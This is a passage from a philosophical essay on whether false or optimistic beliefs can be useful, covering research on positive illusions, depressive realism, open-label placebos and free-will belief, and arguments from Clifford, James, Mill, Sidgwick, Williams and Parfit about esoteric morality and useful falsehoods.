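When nothing is at stake, as with Walter's orchard, a hedonist should want complete certainty. Brunnermeier and Parker think real people roughly follow this pattern. They cite experiments in which people reported optimistic probabilities especially when nothing depended on them, and the accuracy of professionals such as weather forecasters and oddsmakers.

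A pluralist who values accuracy by the Brier score can add a loss of *w* × (*c* − *p*)² ÷ 2. The best credence is then *p* + *a* ÷ (*k* + *w*), so valuing truth for its own sake has the same effect as raising the stakes. With *w* at 1, the best credence in the original example falls from 0.6 to 0.55. It stays above 0.5 because the Brier score also puts almost no penalty on a tiny error. If no decision depends on the belief, the pluralist's best credence is 0.6, while the hedonist's is 1. Someone who counts only half of the pleasure that goes beyond what the evidence supports also gets 0.55 in the original example.

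The formula leaves out disappointment, which would lower *a*, and the benefits of trying harder, which Brunnermeier and Parker's basic model also omits. In that model, any change in behavior caused by optimism leaves people worse off, so the whole gain comes from anticipation. People may even buy something like a lottery ticket, an investment that loses money on average but has a small chance of a huge return. They can overrate the ticket's chances, but they can't look forward to winning unless they buy one.

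Brunnermeier and Parker's model also applies to bets between people. In one example, 78% of people are too optimistic about a risky asset and buy it, while the other 22% are too pessimistic and bet against it. The no-betting rule would not justify these trades, just as it did not justify Ann and Bill's bet on the oil price. But a hedonist who counts the pleasure of expecting to win might conclude that both sides are better off for betting.

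### Positive illusions

The formula shows only that optimism could make people happier. In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that it does. They claimed that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic, and that these "positive illusions" help them to be happy and work well. Many clinical psychologists had held that mental health requires seeing oneself accurately.

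Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, pooled research on unrealistically positive self-views from 299 samples totalling 126,916 people. In the 237 studies where people reported their own happiness or depression, those with more inflated self-views tended to report being happier or less depressed. The correlation of 0.18 is reliable but weak, accounting for about 3% of the differences between people.

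Many of these studies measured inflated self-views with questionnaires on narcissism or on the wish to look good, and someone who scores high may simply have a lot to be proud of. Dufner and colleagues therefore looked separately at 25 studies that compared self-views with an outside standard, such as a test score or other people's ratings. In these studies, the correlation between inflated self-views and adjustment was 0.20. In 10 studies that followed people over time, inflated self-views also predicted better adjustment later, after the researchers allowed for how well adjusted people were at the start.

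The psychology blog Replication Index objects that the clearest results depend on self-ratings. People who flatter themselves about their intelligence may also flatter themselves about how happy they are. Dufner and colleagues anticipated this and looked at 29 studies in which friends, relatives or clinicians rated people's adjustment. The correlation fell to 0.12 but didn't disappear. They left out three further studies that measured inflation by subtracting other people's ratings from self-ratings, and also used other people's ratings to measure adjustment. These found a negative correlation, but the method tends to produce one automatically, because people whom others dislike get low ratings, which make them look both self-inflating and poorly adjusted.

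Thinking too well of oneself helped people's relationships less. Strangers liked self-enhancers slightly more (a correlation of 0.11), but people who had met them before did not. People who overrated their competence or dominance also seemed less warm to others. A consequentialist has to count these effects on other people as well as the self-enhancer's own happiness.

These correlations may show only that it helps to think well of oneself, whether or not the view is accurate. Suppose Carla and Dana both rate their reasoning ability at 8 out of 10, but Carla's test score is 8 and Dana's is 5. If they are equally happy, the benefit comes from thinking well of oneself, and Dana's mistake adds nothing to it. *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?* (Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, 2019) tested this against rival hypotheses, using data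 from five studies with 2,823 people. It compared people's views of their own reasoning and vocabulary with their test results. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was how positive people's views of themselves were. The evidence generally went against the ideas that accuracy helps and that slight exaggeration is ideal.

This result helps neither side much. A hedonist can say that Dana should keep her illusion, since she would be less happy if she rated herself at 5. But a defender of truth can answer that she would do as well if she improved until her view was accurate, or if she found something she was actually good at.

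The evidence that the illusions help is weaker for physical health. Zell, Stockus and colleagues (2022), in *Self-enhancement and physical health*, pooled 87 studies of 22,415 people and found a correlation of only 0.01 between self-enhancement and physical health. The correlation was 0.09 when people rated their own health, but −0.13 when researchers measured things like blood pressure or stress hormones. People who think too well of themselves therefore seem to report better health without being healthier.

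The evidence on personal finances is even less favourable to false beliefs. In *Neither an optimist nor a pessimist be*, David de Meza and Chris Dawson followed 1,601 British people for 18 years, comparing their financial expectations each year with what happened. People with accurate expectations had the highest long-run wellbeing, measured by life satisfaction and psychological distress. Wellbeing was 13.5% lower for the most optimistic and 21.8% lower for the most pessimistic.

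These results don't necessarily conflict with Dufner and colleagues' findings. An inflated opinion of one's vocabulary does little harm, but financial expectations affect how much people save and what jobs they take. The Conversation's summary of the research, *Why realism is the key to wellbeing*, names career and saving decisions as especially prone to harmful mistakes. In the formula, these decisions have a high *k*. The study can't show that the mistaken expectations caused the lower wellbeing, though, because something else, such as an unstable working life, might cause both.

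### Are depressed people more realistic?

If illusions keep people happy, we might expect unhappy people to see more clearly. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported something like this in 1979. They asked 288 students, half of them depressed, to judge how much control pressing a button gave them over a light. The depressed students judged their control quite accurately, while the others tended to overestimate theirs. Psychologists call this idea depressive realism.

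Later evidence has been much weaker. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a blog review of the research, cites a 2012 analysis by Moore and Fresco that combined 75 studies of 7,305 people. On average, both depressed and non-depressed people were too positive. The depressed were less so, but the effect was tiny, at 0.07 of a standard deviation, and smaller still in studies that judged people against an objective standard. When researchers asked people to forecast results at the 2010 football World Cup, the more depressed forecasters were less accurate.

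Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the button experiment with about 250 online workers and 134 students, after registering their plan in advance. In each of 40 rounds, people chose whether to press the button and then saw whether the light came on. Some had no control over the light, which came on a quarter or three quarters of the time regardless. Others had some control. People with more depressive symptoms didn't judge their control more accurately. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms overestimated their control, though the researchers thought anxiety might explain this. Depression also made no difference to how well people estimated their scores on an intelligence test. Moore said in a University of California, Berkeley press release, republished by Neuroscience News, that the results had undermined his own belief in depressive realism.

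A more recent study by Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues, reported in PsyPost's *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, found that depressed people are too pessimistic in their beliefs about common life events. So the research gives little reason to think that people have to choose between accuracy and happiness. It also doesn't show that accurate beliefs protect anyone from depression. At most it removes one argument for illusions, that seeing clearly makes people miserable.

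### Preferring not to know

Some people avoid a truth that is easy to get and matters a great deal. Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disease that usually begins in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they have inherited it years before any symptoms appear, but there is no cure. Before the test existed, many people at risk said they would take it. In the United States, fewer than one in ten have done so.

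The economist Emily Oster and the neurologists Ira Shoulson and E. Ray Dorsey (2013) found that untested people at risk of Huntington's disease were too optimistic about their health. These people made decisions, such as when to retire, much as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. Oster and her co-authors thought Brunnermeier and Parker's model could explain this.

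The people who took the test mostly coped. In a Canadian study of 135 people by Sandi Wiggins and colleagues (1992), both those who learned that their risk was higher and those who learned that it was lower were less depressed a year later than those who had declined the test or got an uninformative result. Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues (1999) collected reports on 4,527 people tested around the world and found that 44 of them, about 1%, had killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. But people who ask for the test probably expect to cope with the result, and clinics usually counsel them first, so these figures are a poor guide to how everyone else would fare.

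Suppose Nora has a 50% chance of being free of the gene but puts it at 80%. If certainty that she is healthy would give her 10 units of contentment, her hope gives her 8. If people like her took the test, half would rise to 10 and half would fall to 0, for an average of 5. They would lose an average of 3 units, so the test would be worth taking only if better planning made up for the loss.

Nora can't reason this way herself. She thinks she has an 80% chance of good news, so she expects an average of 8 units of contentment whether or not she takes the test. She has a reason of her own to avoid it only if, weighted by the odds she believes, the bad news would hurt her more than the good news would please her. For example, if a credence of 0.8 gave her 9 units of contentment, she would expect the test to lower her contentment by 1. Only someone who knows the real odds can see the rest of the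 benefit she gets from her optimism.

### Placebos without deception

Researchers can use placebos, pills with no active ingredient, to test directly whether a benefit that seems to come from a false belief requires one. Patients often feel better after taking a placebo, and doctors long assumed that this happens only if the patient thinks the pill is real.

Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010) tested openly labelled placebos on 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. They told the patients that the pills were inert, like sugar pills, and that placebos had produced real improvement in earlier trials. About half the patients took the pills for three weeks, and the rest got no treatment but the same attention from staff. At the end, 59% of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

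The patients knew which group they were in, and those without pills may have been disappointed. The patients also rated their own relief. In a 2025 review of 60 trials of open placebos, Johannes Fendel and colleagues found a modest average benefit, but hardly any on outcomes that didn't depend on what people reported. For pain or bowel discomfort, how people feel is most of what matters, so a hedonist can still count the reported relief as a real gain if patients weren't just being polite to the researchers.

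When open placebos work as well as secret ones, hedonists and pluralists have nothing to disagree about, because the patient gets the relief and keeps her true belief about the pill. If secret placebos work better, using them is justified only if the extra relief outweighs the deception and any loss of trust.

### Choosing to be wrong

Even if some errors are beneficial, Yudkowsky argues in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* that nobody can deliberately choose the right ones. To know which errors will make you happier, you need an accurate view of what they will lead to, and once you have that view, you can no longer believe the error. The formula *p* + *a* ÷ *k* has the same problem, because you can't set your credence slightly above the real chance without knowing the real chance.

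Yudkowsky's example is a driver who overrates her skill and doesn't wear a seat belt. She is comfortable for days or years and may then be paralysed in a crash. She can't weigh the comfort against the danger unless she knows how well she drives, and then she can't go on overrating herself. Her only other choice is to stay biased without knowing the danger. Yudkowsky also doubts that people can make themselves believe things at will.

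One reply is that people can reasonably decide whether to learn a truth without knowing what it is. They do this whenever they decide that some information isn't worth the trouble of getting. Marta made such a decision when she asked Joan not to tell her of any affair.

This works for Marta because she was right that nothing she did depended on knowing. Overconfident people will often be wrong about that too. Suppose the driver choosing between the bridge road and the detour is 95% sure that the bridge is open. She will value a phone call to the village at 0.3 units, but if the real chance is only 60%, the call is worth 2.4. The same overconfidence that makes the call valuable leads her to undervalue it, so if calling costs 1 unit, she won't call and will lose 1.4 units on average.

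Brunnermeier and Parker instead describe the process that makes beliefs optimistic as hard-wired and unconscious, so nobody chooses the beliefs or has to know the truth and then forget it. They suggest that people start out too hopeful and think harder when more is at stake.

Such a process would have to detect high stakes, and it might miss them with seat belts, since almost every trip ends safely. It would also respond only to the harm an error does to the person who makes it. In Clifford's story, the shipowner collects the insurance money when the ship goes down. If his own stakes are 1, *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.1, his best credence that the ship is safe is 0.6. If we count the passengers and put the stakes at 100, the best credence falls to 0.501. Even an ideal process for making individuals happy would therefore make them too optimistic, from a consequentialist's point of view, whenever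 other people bear the risk.

Another reply is that someone else can choose the false belief. Walter's nurse knows that the orchard is gone, and she can keep quiet without forgetting anything, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to her. But she has to be right that nothing Walter will do depends on the orchard, and he knows more about that than she does.

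## Useful falsehoods as public policy

Walter's nurse has to judge what one belief does for one dying man, but schools, churches and governments teach the same beliefs to millions of people, who will use them in situations no teacher can foresee. A consequentialist deciding whether a society should ever encourage a useful falsehood has to consider people's habits of thought as well as the falsehood itself.

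### Clifford on careless belief

In *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford used the shipowner who talked himself into trusting his ship to argue that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. He compared careless belief to theft. Stealing money may do no harm, because the owner may not miss it or might have spent it badly, but it makes the thief dishonest, and a society of thieves can't hold together. A careless belief may likewise turn out true or never affect what anyone does, but holding it makes a person more credulous. Credulity also spreads, because people who welcome comforting stories encourage their neighbours to lie to them.

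Clifford described this as a wrong against humanity, but a consequentialist can restate it as an argument about dispositions, or tendencies to think or act in a certain way. Suppose Greta convinces herself, on poor evidence, that a medium brings her messages from her dead sister, and the comfort is worth 5 units. Let *d* be the increase this lapse causes in her chance of being careless on each of 200 later occasions. On one occasion in 50, her carelessness would do 20 units of harm. The expected harm is *d* × 200 × (1 ÷ 50) × 20, or 80*d*, so the comfort outweighs it only if *d* is below about 6 percentage points.

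A pluralist also counts the later false beliefs as losses in themselves. If carelessness on all 200 occasions would replace 60 true beliefs with false ones, at a loss of 1 unit each, the total loss rises to 140*d* and the limit falls to about 3.6 points. The false belief about the medium lowers the limit further.

Nobody knows how large *d* is, and Clifford offered no evidence. Isaac Newton spent years trying to date the events foretold in biblical prophecy and remained a careful physicist. So the argument supports a strong general habit of checking beliefs, but not a rule that holds "always, everywhere". Clifford had a better answer to the worry that his rule would leave people unable to act. He said they can act on probabilities without believing more than the evidence supports.

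Clifford's rule concerns evidence, not truth, so it doesn't condemn someone who believes a falsehood on good evidence, such as a pupil who reads it in a normally reliable textbook. The damage to intellectual habits begins when somebody has to protect the falsehood, because teachers must then discourage awkward questions and keep certain books out of reach. Clifford called the life of a person who avoids doubts in this way "one long sin against mankind".

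### James's reply

William James answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896), arguing that our "passional nature" may and must decide between two propositions when we face a genuine option that the evidence cannot settle (reprinted in PBS's *The Question of God*). An option is genuine if we could really believe either side, can't avoid choosing, and have a lot at stake. Scientists seldom face such options. James gives the example of a chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis that fails and loses only time (Oklahoma State University, *Unit 2*).

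James's principle doesn't excuse the shipowner, who could have settled the question by having the ship inspected. It applies best to beliefs that help make themselves true. James observed that a few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because the robbers count on one another, while each passenger fears that nobody will back her up. Suppose there are 50 passengers, and each will resist if she expects at least ten others to. If they all expect help, they all resist, and if they all expect none, nobody does. Their expectations are correct either way, but the outcome is much better when they resist.

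A government can therefore do good by encouraging trust before there is much evidence for it. But nobody on the second train ends up with a false belief, so the case doesn't show that falsehoods are useful. If only five passengers expected help, they would stand up without the others and perhaps be shot.

### Mill on truth and usefulness

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considered the view that certain doctrines should be protected from criticism because society needs them, whether or not they are true. Its defenders thought they could avoid claiming to be infallible about what is true. Mill replied that they were claiming to be infallible about what is useful, which is just as open to dispute.

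Mill also rejected the compromise of letting critics dispute a doctrine's usefulness but not its truth. "The truth of an opinion is part of its utility," he wrote, and many critics think a doctrine harmful mainly because they think it false. Forbidding them to call it false takes away their best argument. Mill attributed to "the best men" the stronger view that no false belief can be really useful. Harry's belief about his flight refutes that view if we take it literally, but Mill's argument doesn't need it. For a hedonist, a doctrine's truth is good evidence that it will be useful, while for a pluralist it is literally part of the doctrine's value.

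Suppose officials think there is an 80% chance that teaching people to expect punishment after death does 10 units of good, and a 20% chance that it does 30 units of harm. The expected value is 8 − 6 = 2, so they teach it and ban criticism. If free debate would reveal whether the teaching does good or harm, society could drop it in the harmful case, for an expected value of 8. The ban therefore lowers the expected value by 6 units.

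However, debate may weaken the belief as well as test it. If debate destroyed half of the good the teaching does, allowing debate would still be worth 4 units. If it destroyed all of the good, allowing debate would be worth nothing, and the ban would be better. Mill's argument is therefore weakest for beliefs that are useful only as long as nobody examines them. But the officials' figure of 80% is also an opinion that they have protected from criticism. Mill pointed out that the Athenians who executed Socrates for corrupting the young probably judged him sincerely.

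### Sidgwick's secret morality

If believing consequentialism made people act worse, a consequentialist would have a reason to teach them something else.

Sidgwick began with exceptions to moral rules that utilitarians can defend in public. For example, someone asked how he voted in a secret ballot might reasonably lie. The lie misleads a person who has no right to know, and if people come to distrust all such answers, that only makes the ballot more secret. Since every voter has the same reason to lie, a utilitarian can recommend the exception to everyone.

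Some acts may be right only because few people do them. Sidgwick thought that a few breaches of a useful rule may do good as long as most people keep it, just as one traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. Society can openly permit celibacy, for example, because most people will want to marry anyway. But people avoid lying partly because they think it wrong. If everyone agreed that occasional lies were acceptable, this restraint would weaken, and lies would become too common to be harmless.

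Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do in secret, or to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate openly, and to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He published these conclusions in a book, but added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

He thought the opportunity would rarely arise. A conscientious person could hardly ever be sure that a breach would do no harm, and hiding it would damage their own habit of truthfulness. The problem would also disappear in a society of enlightened utilitarians, since none of them could expect the others to follow a different rule.

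### Williams's objection

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. It divides society into a class that understands the real justification for moral rules and a class that simply follows them. Williams had argued earlier, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), that a utilitarian elite governing people with other values would have to manipulate them. The elite would either ignore what they demanded or make sure they demanded nothing inconvenient, and it would probably need coercion to stay in power.

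Consequentialists can count the harm done by coercion and lost trust, which may be reason enough to reject rule by a secretive elite. But if the deception is gentle and nobody ever discovers it, a hedonist has no objection left. A preference theorist can still object if people want not to be deceived, and a pluralist can object that people hold a false view of something important.

Even the pluralist doesn't capture all of Williams's complaint. An elite that secretly believes a false moral theory could, for its own purposes, teach everyone else the true one. It would still be manipulating people, even though their beliefs would be true. The wrong lies in how the rulers treat them, and a consequentialist who wants to count that treatment as bad in itself has to add it to her list of goods and evils separately.

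Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, considers whether Clifford's rule explains the objection, since insiders have to hide evidence from everyone else. He thinks the rule is too strict, because considerations such as privacy can give people a duty not to pursue evidence. His own objection is that any moral theory imposes burdens, and nobody can judge whether a burden is justified without hearing from the people who bear it. Someone who has never watched a friend die in combat can't fully tell how heavily a duty to fight burdens a soldier. This is a good reason to consult people, but an elite could ask soldiers about their experience without telling them why. Cholbi needs the further claim that it matters whether soldiers could accept the burden on reflection, and a hedonist will say that only its effect on their experience matters.

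### Theories that advise against believing them

A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standards, people ought not to believe it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that a self-effacing theory could still be true. Suppose that utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but Satan makes everyone who believes it cause misery. By utilitarian standards, people should then believe something else, but Satan's interference is no evidence against utilitarianism. Parfit distinguished the theory people morally ought to try to believe from the theory the evidence supports. The same distinction arose with Winston's belief that he is free.

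Williams wrote that utilitarianism would no longer deserve the name if it only demanded that people think in whatever way was best. Parfit replied that the theory could still have effects, since people's belief in it would have led them to their new beliefs. He admitted that whether such a theory can be correct depends on what morality is. If morality is something like a public agreement, a theory that people can't openly acknowledge to one another can't be correct.

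Parfit doubted that consequentialism would ever require everyone to stop believing it. People who had made themselves believe another morality, and forgotten why, wouldn't revise it if circumstances changed and their new morality began to make nuclear war more likely. They would have lost the knowledge they needed to tell when an error had stopped being useful, like a person who tries to choose her own errors. Parfit therefore suggested that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep proof of what the rest had done. They would hold no special office and would reveal the proof only if the new morality became disastrous.

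In *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, Venkatesh points out that a theory can be bad for everyone to believe and still good for one person to believe. He uses Feldman's example of a child who falls through the ice on a pond. If two adults go to help, the ice will break and they will all be in danger, but an adult who knows that nobody else will go should go. Similarly, if everyone broke promises whenever it seemed best, nobody would trust promises, but one politician who broke them to get into office and relieve poverty might do more good than harm. Venkatesh concludes that consequentialism may imply that each person should accept it and that society as a whole should not, which he admits is odd.

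### Railton's agent

Peter Railton's answer (1984) requires no deception. He describes Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and makes an extra trip to see her because she seems depressed. Asked whether the fare would have done more good if donated to famine relief, Juan says that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. Juan seldom calculates consequences, and he makes the trip because he loves Linda. But if he came to think that his way of life did more harm than good, he would try to change it.

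Juan accepts consequentialism but acts mostly from other motives, so nobody has to deceive him. Cholbi calls theories that recommend acting from other motives "indirect" and distinguishes them from "esoteric" theories, which recommend that some people remain ignorant of the truth. Calculation takes time and people tend to cheat in their own favour, which are reasons to rely on simple rules, but someone can follow simple rules while knowing why they are useful.

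Williams argued that a utilitarian would have trouble combining her theory with true loyalty or honesty, because being truly loyal or honest means seeing these qualities as good in themselves, while she sees them only as means. She would need "some kind of willed forgetting" to stop her theory from undermining her loyalty under pressure.

On a hedonist theory, truth is not good in itself. If teaching children that it is makes them more honest, the hedonist has found a useful falsehood about truth. She can avoid teaching it if it is enough for people to care about truth for its own sake, as a chess player cares about winning, without believing that it is good in itself. Williams would say that this isn't enough, because the caring can't survive without the belief. Neither side has settled whether it can, which is a psychological question.

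### A surgeon and a charity appeal

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept Sidgwick's conclusion. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), they argue that some acts are right only if virtually nobody finds out about them. They discuss a surgeon who could let a patient die during an operation and use the organs to save four others, for a net gain of three lives. If discovery would frighten so many people away from hospitals that 1,000 would die, she should do it only when the chance of discovery is below 3 in 1,000, and she would have to be very confident of her estimate.

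They add that it is good for people to disapprove of such acts, so our horror at the surgeon is not strong evidence against consequentialism. This explanation is reasonable, but it protects the theory from almost any counterexample, because consequentialists can usually describe a conflicting intuition as a useful one.

Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know and teach. Hooker is a rule consequentialist, so he judges acts by the rules it would be best for people generally to accept. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) argues that the usual defences of such a requirement fail.

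Charity is a more ordinary example. In *Singer and the Noble Lie* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer publicly asks people to give about a tenth of their income because asking for as much as utilitarianism demands would put them off. Suppose 100 people earn $50,000 each. An appeal for half their income that persuades 2 of them raises $50,000, while an appeal for a tenth that persuades 30 raises $150,000.

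The smaller request can be made without a falsehood. "Please give a tenth" asserts nothing false, but "a tenth is all that morality requires" is false if utilitarianism is true. If the first wording raises as much money, a utilitarian who values true belief for its own sake should choose it. A utilitarian who doesn't has no reason to prefer either wording, unless people might discover the falsehood and lose trust in her.

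### The cost of a false moral theory

Suppose an elite persuades a million people to believe a false moral theory, and each is *b* units happier as a result. A hedonist approves whenever *b* is positive. If having the true theory instead of a false one is worth *w* to each person, a pluralist approves only if *b* is greater than *w*. The size of the population makes no difference, because it multiplies both the gain and the loss. But *w* should be fairly large, because a moral theory is general and bears on much of what people do. The secret surgeon leaves only a few people with false beliefs, so the pluralist judges her almost as the hedonist does.

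People who are taught a false moral theory may lose less truth than it seems. Most lies do harm, so people who think lying is wrong in itself are usually right that a particular lie is wrong, though mistaken about why. Suppose they judge 980 out of 1,000 acts correctly over a lifetime, while people who try to calculate consequences judge 950 correctly because they favour themselves. The first group has one false general theory but 30 more true beliefs about particular acts. A pluralist then has to decide whether believing the true theory is worth more than those 30 beliefs, and she may recommend the false theory partly because it leads to more true beliefs.

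### Testing one myth: free will

In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), the philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that a common illusion about free will is useful. He thinks that nobody has the ultimate control over their character and choices that people ordinarily believe in. But he fears that if people fully understood this, they would feel less remorse, take less pride in their achievements, and care less about the difference between punishing the guilty and punishing the innocent. Since most people already have the illusion, he advises being careful about disturbing it and doesn't call for a campaign of deception.

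Philosophers disagree about whether free will is an illusion. In a 2020 survey, about 59% of philosophers favoured the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Smilansky thinks this view leaves out something people need to believe. Researchers can test whether belief in free will is useful without settling whether it is true.

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler tested whether people cheat more after reading that free will is an illusion. In their first experiment, 30 students read either a passage by the biologist Francis Crick dismissing free will or a passage on consciousness that didn't mention it. They then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer, and were told that a fault would make each answer appear unless they pressed the space bar. The Crick group let the answer appear on 14 problems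 on average, and the others on fewer than 10.

In the second experiment, 122 students took a test that paid a dollar for each right answer. Some marked their own tests and paid themselves in private, and among these, the students who had first read statements denying free will took more money. If these results were reliable, a hedonist would have a serious reason to wish that scientists like Crick would not deny free will in public.

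Other researchers mostly failed to reproduce them. A 58-person repeat of the first experiment, part of a large project that repeated published psychology studies, found no reliable difference. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) used the same or very similar methods in five studies of between 162 and 982 people each, with a total of about 2,500. They were largely unsuccessful, and often had trouble changing people's belief in free will at all.

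Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2022), including Schooler, then combined the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Messages against free will weakened people's belief in it slightly, by 0.29 of a standard deviation. But after allowing for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that weakening the belief changed people's behavior.

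These experiments test how reading a short passage affects behaviour, usually a few minutes later. They can't show what would happen if a society stopped believing in free will over several generations, which is what Smilansky fears. But they remove the best direct evidence that the belief keeps people honest.

Belief in free will could also do harm. Azim Shariff and colleagues (2014) found that students who had read Crick's passage recommended a prison sentence about half as long for a fictional killer. If the belief makes people punish more harshly than deterrence or public safety requires, it causes useless suffering. The combined results give little support for this effect on punishment either, so a hedonist doesn't yet have a good reason to protect the belief or to attack it.

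Mill's warning applies to this case. In 2008 an official could have cited a respectable study as evidence that denying free will makes people cheat, and could have discouraged scientists from denying it in public. Later studies undermined this conclusion, and they depended on researchers being free to tell thousands of people that free will is an illusion.
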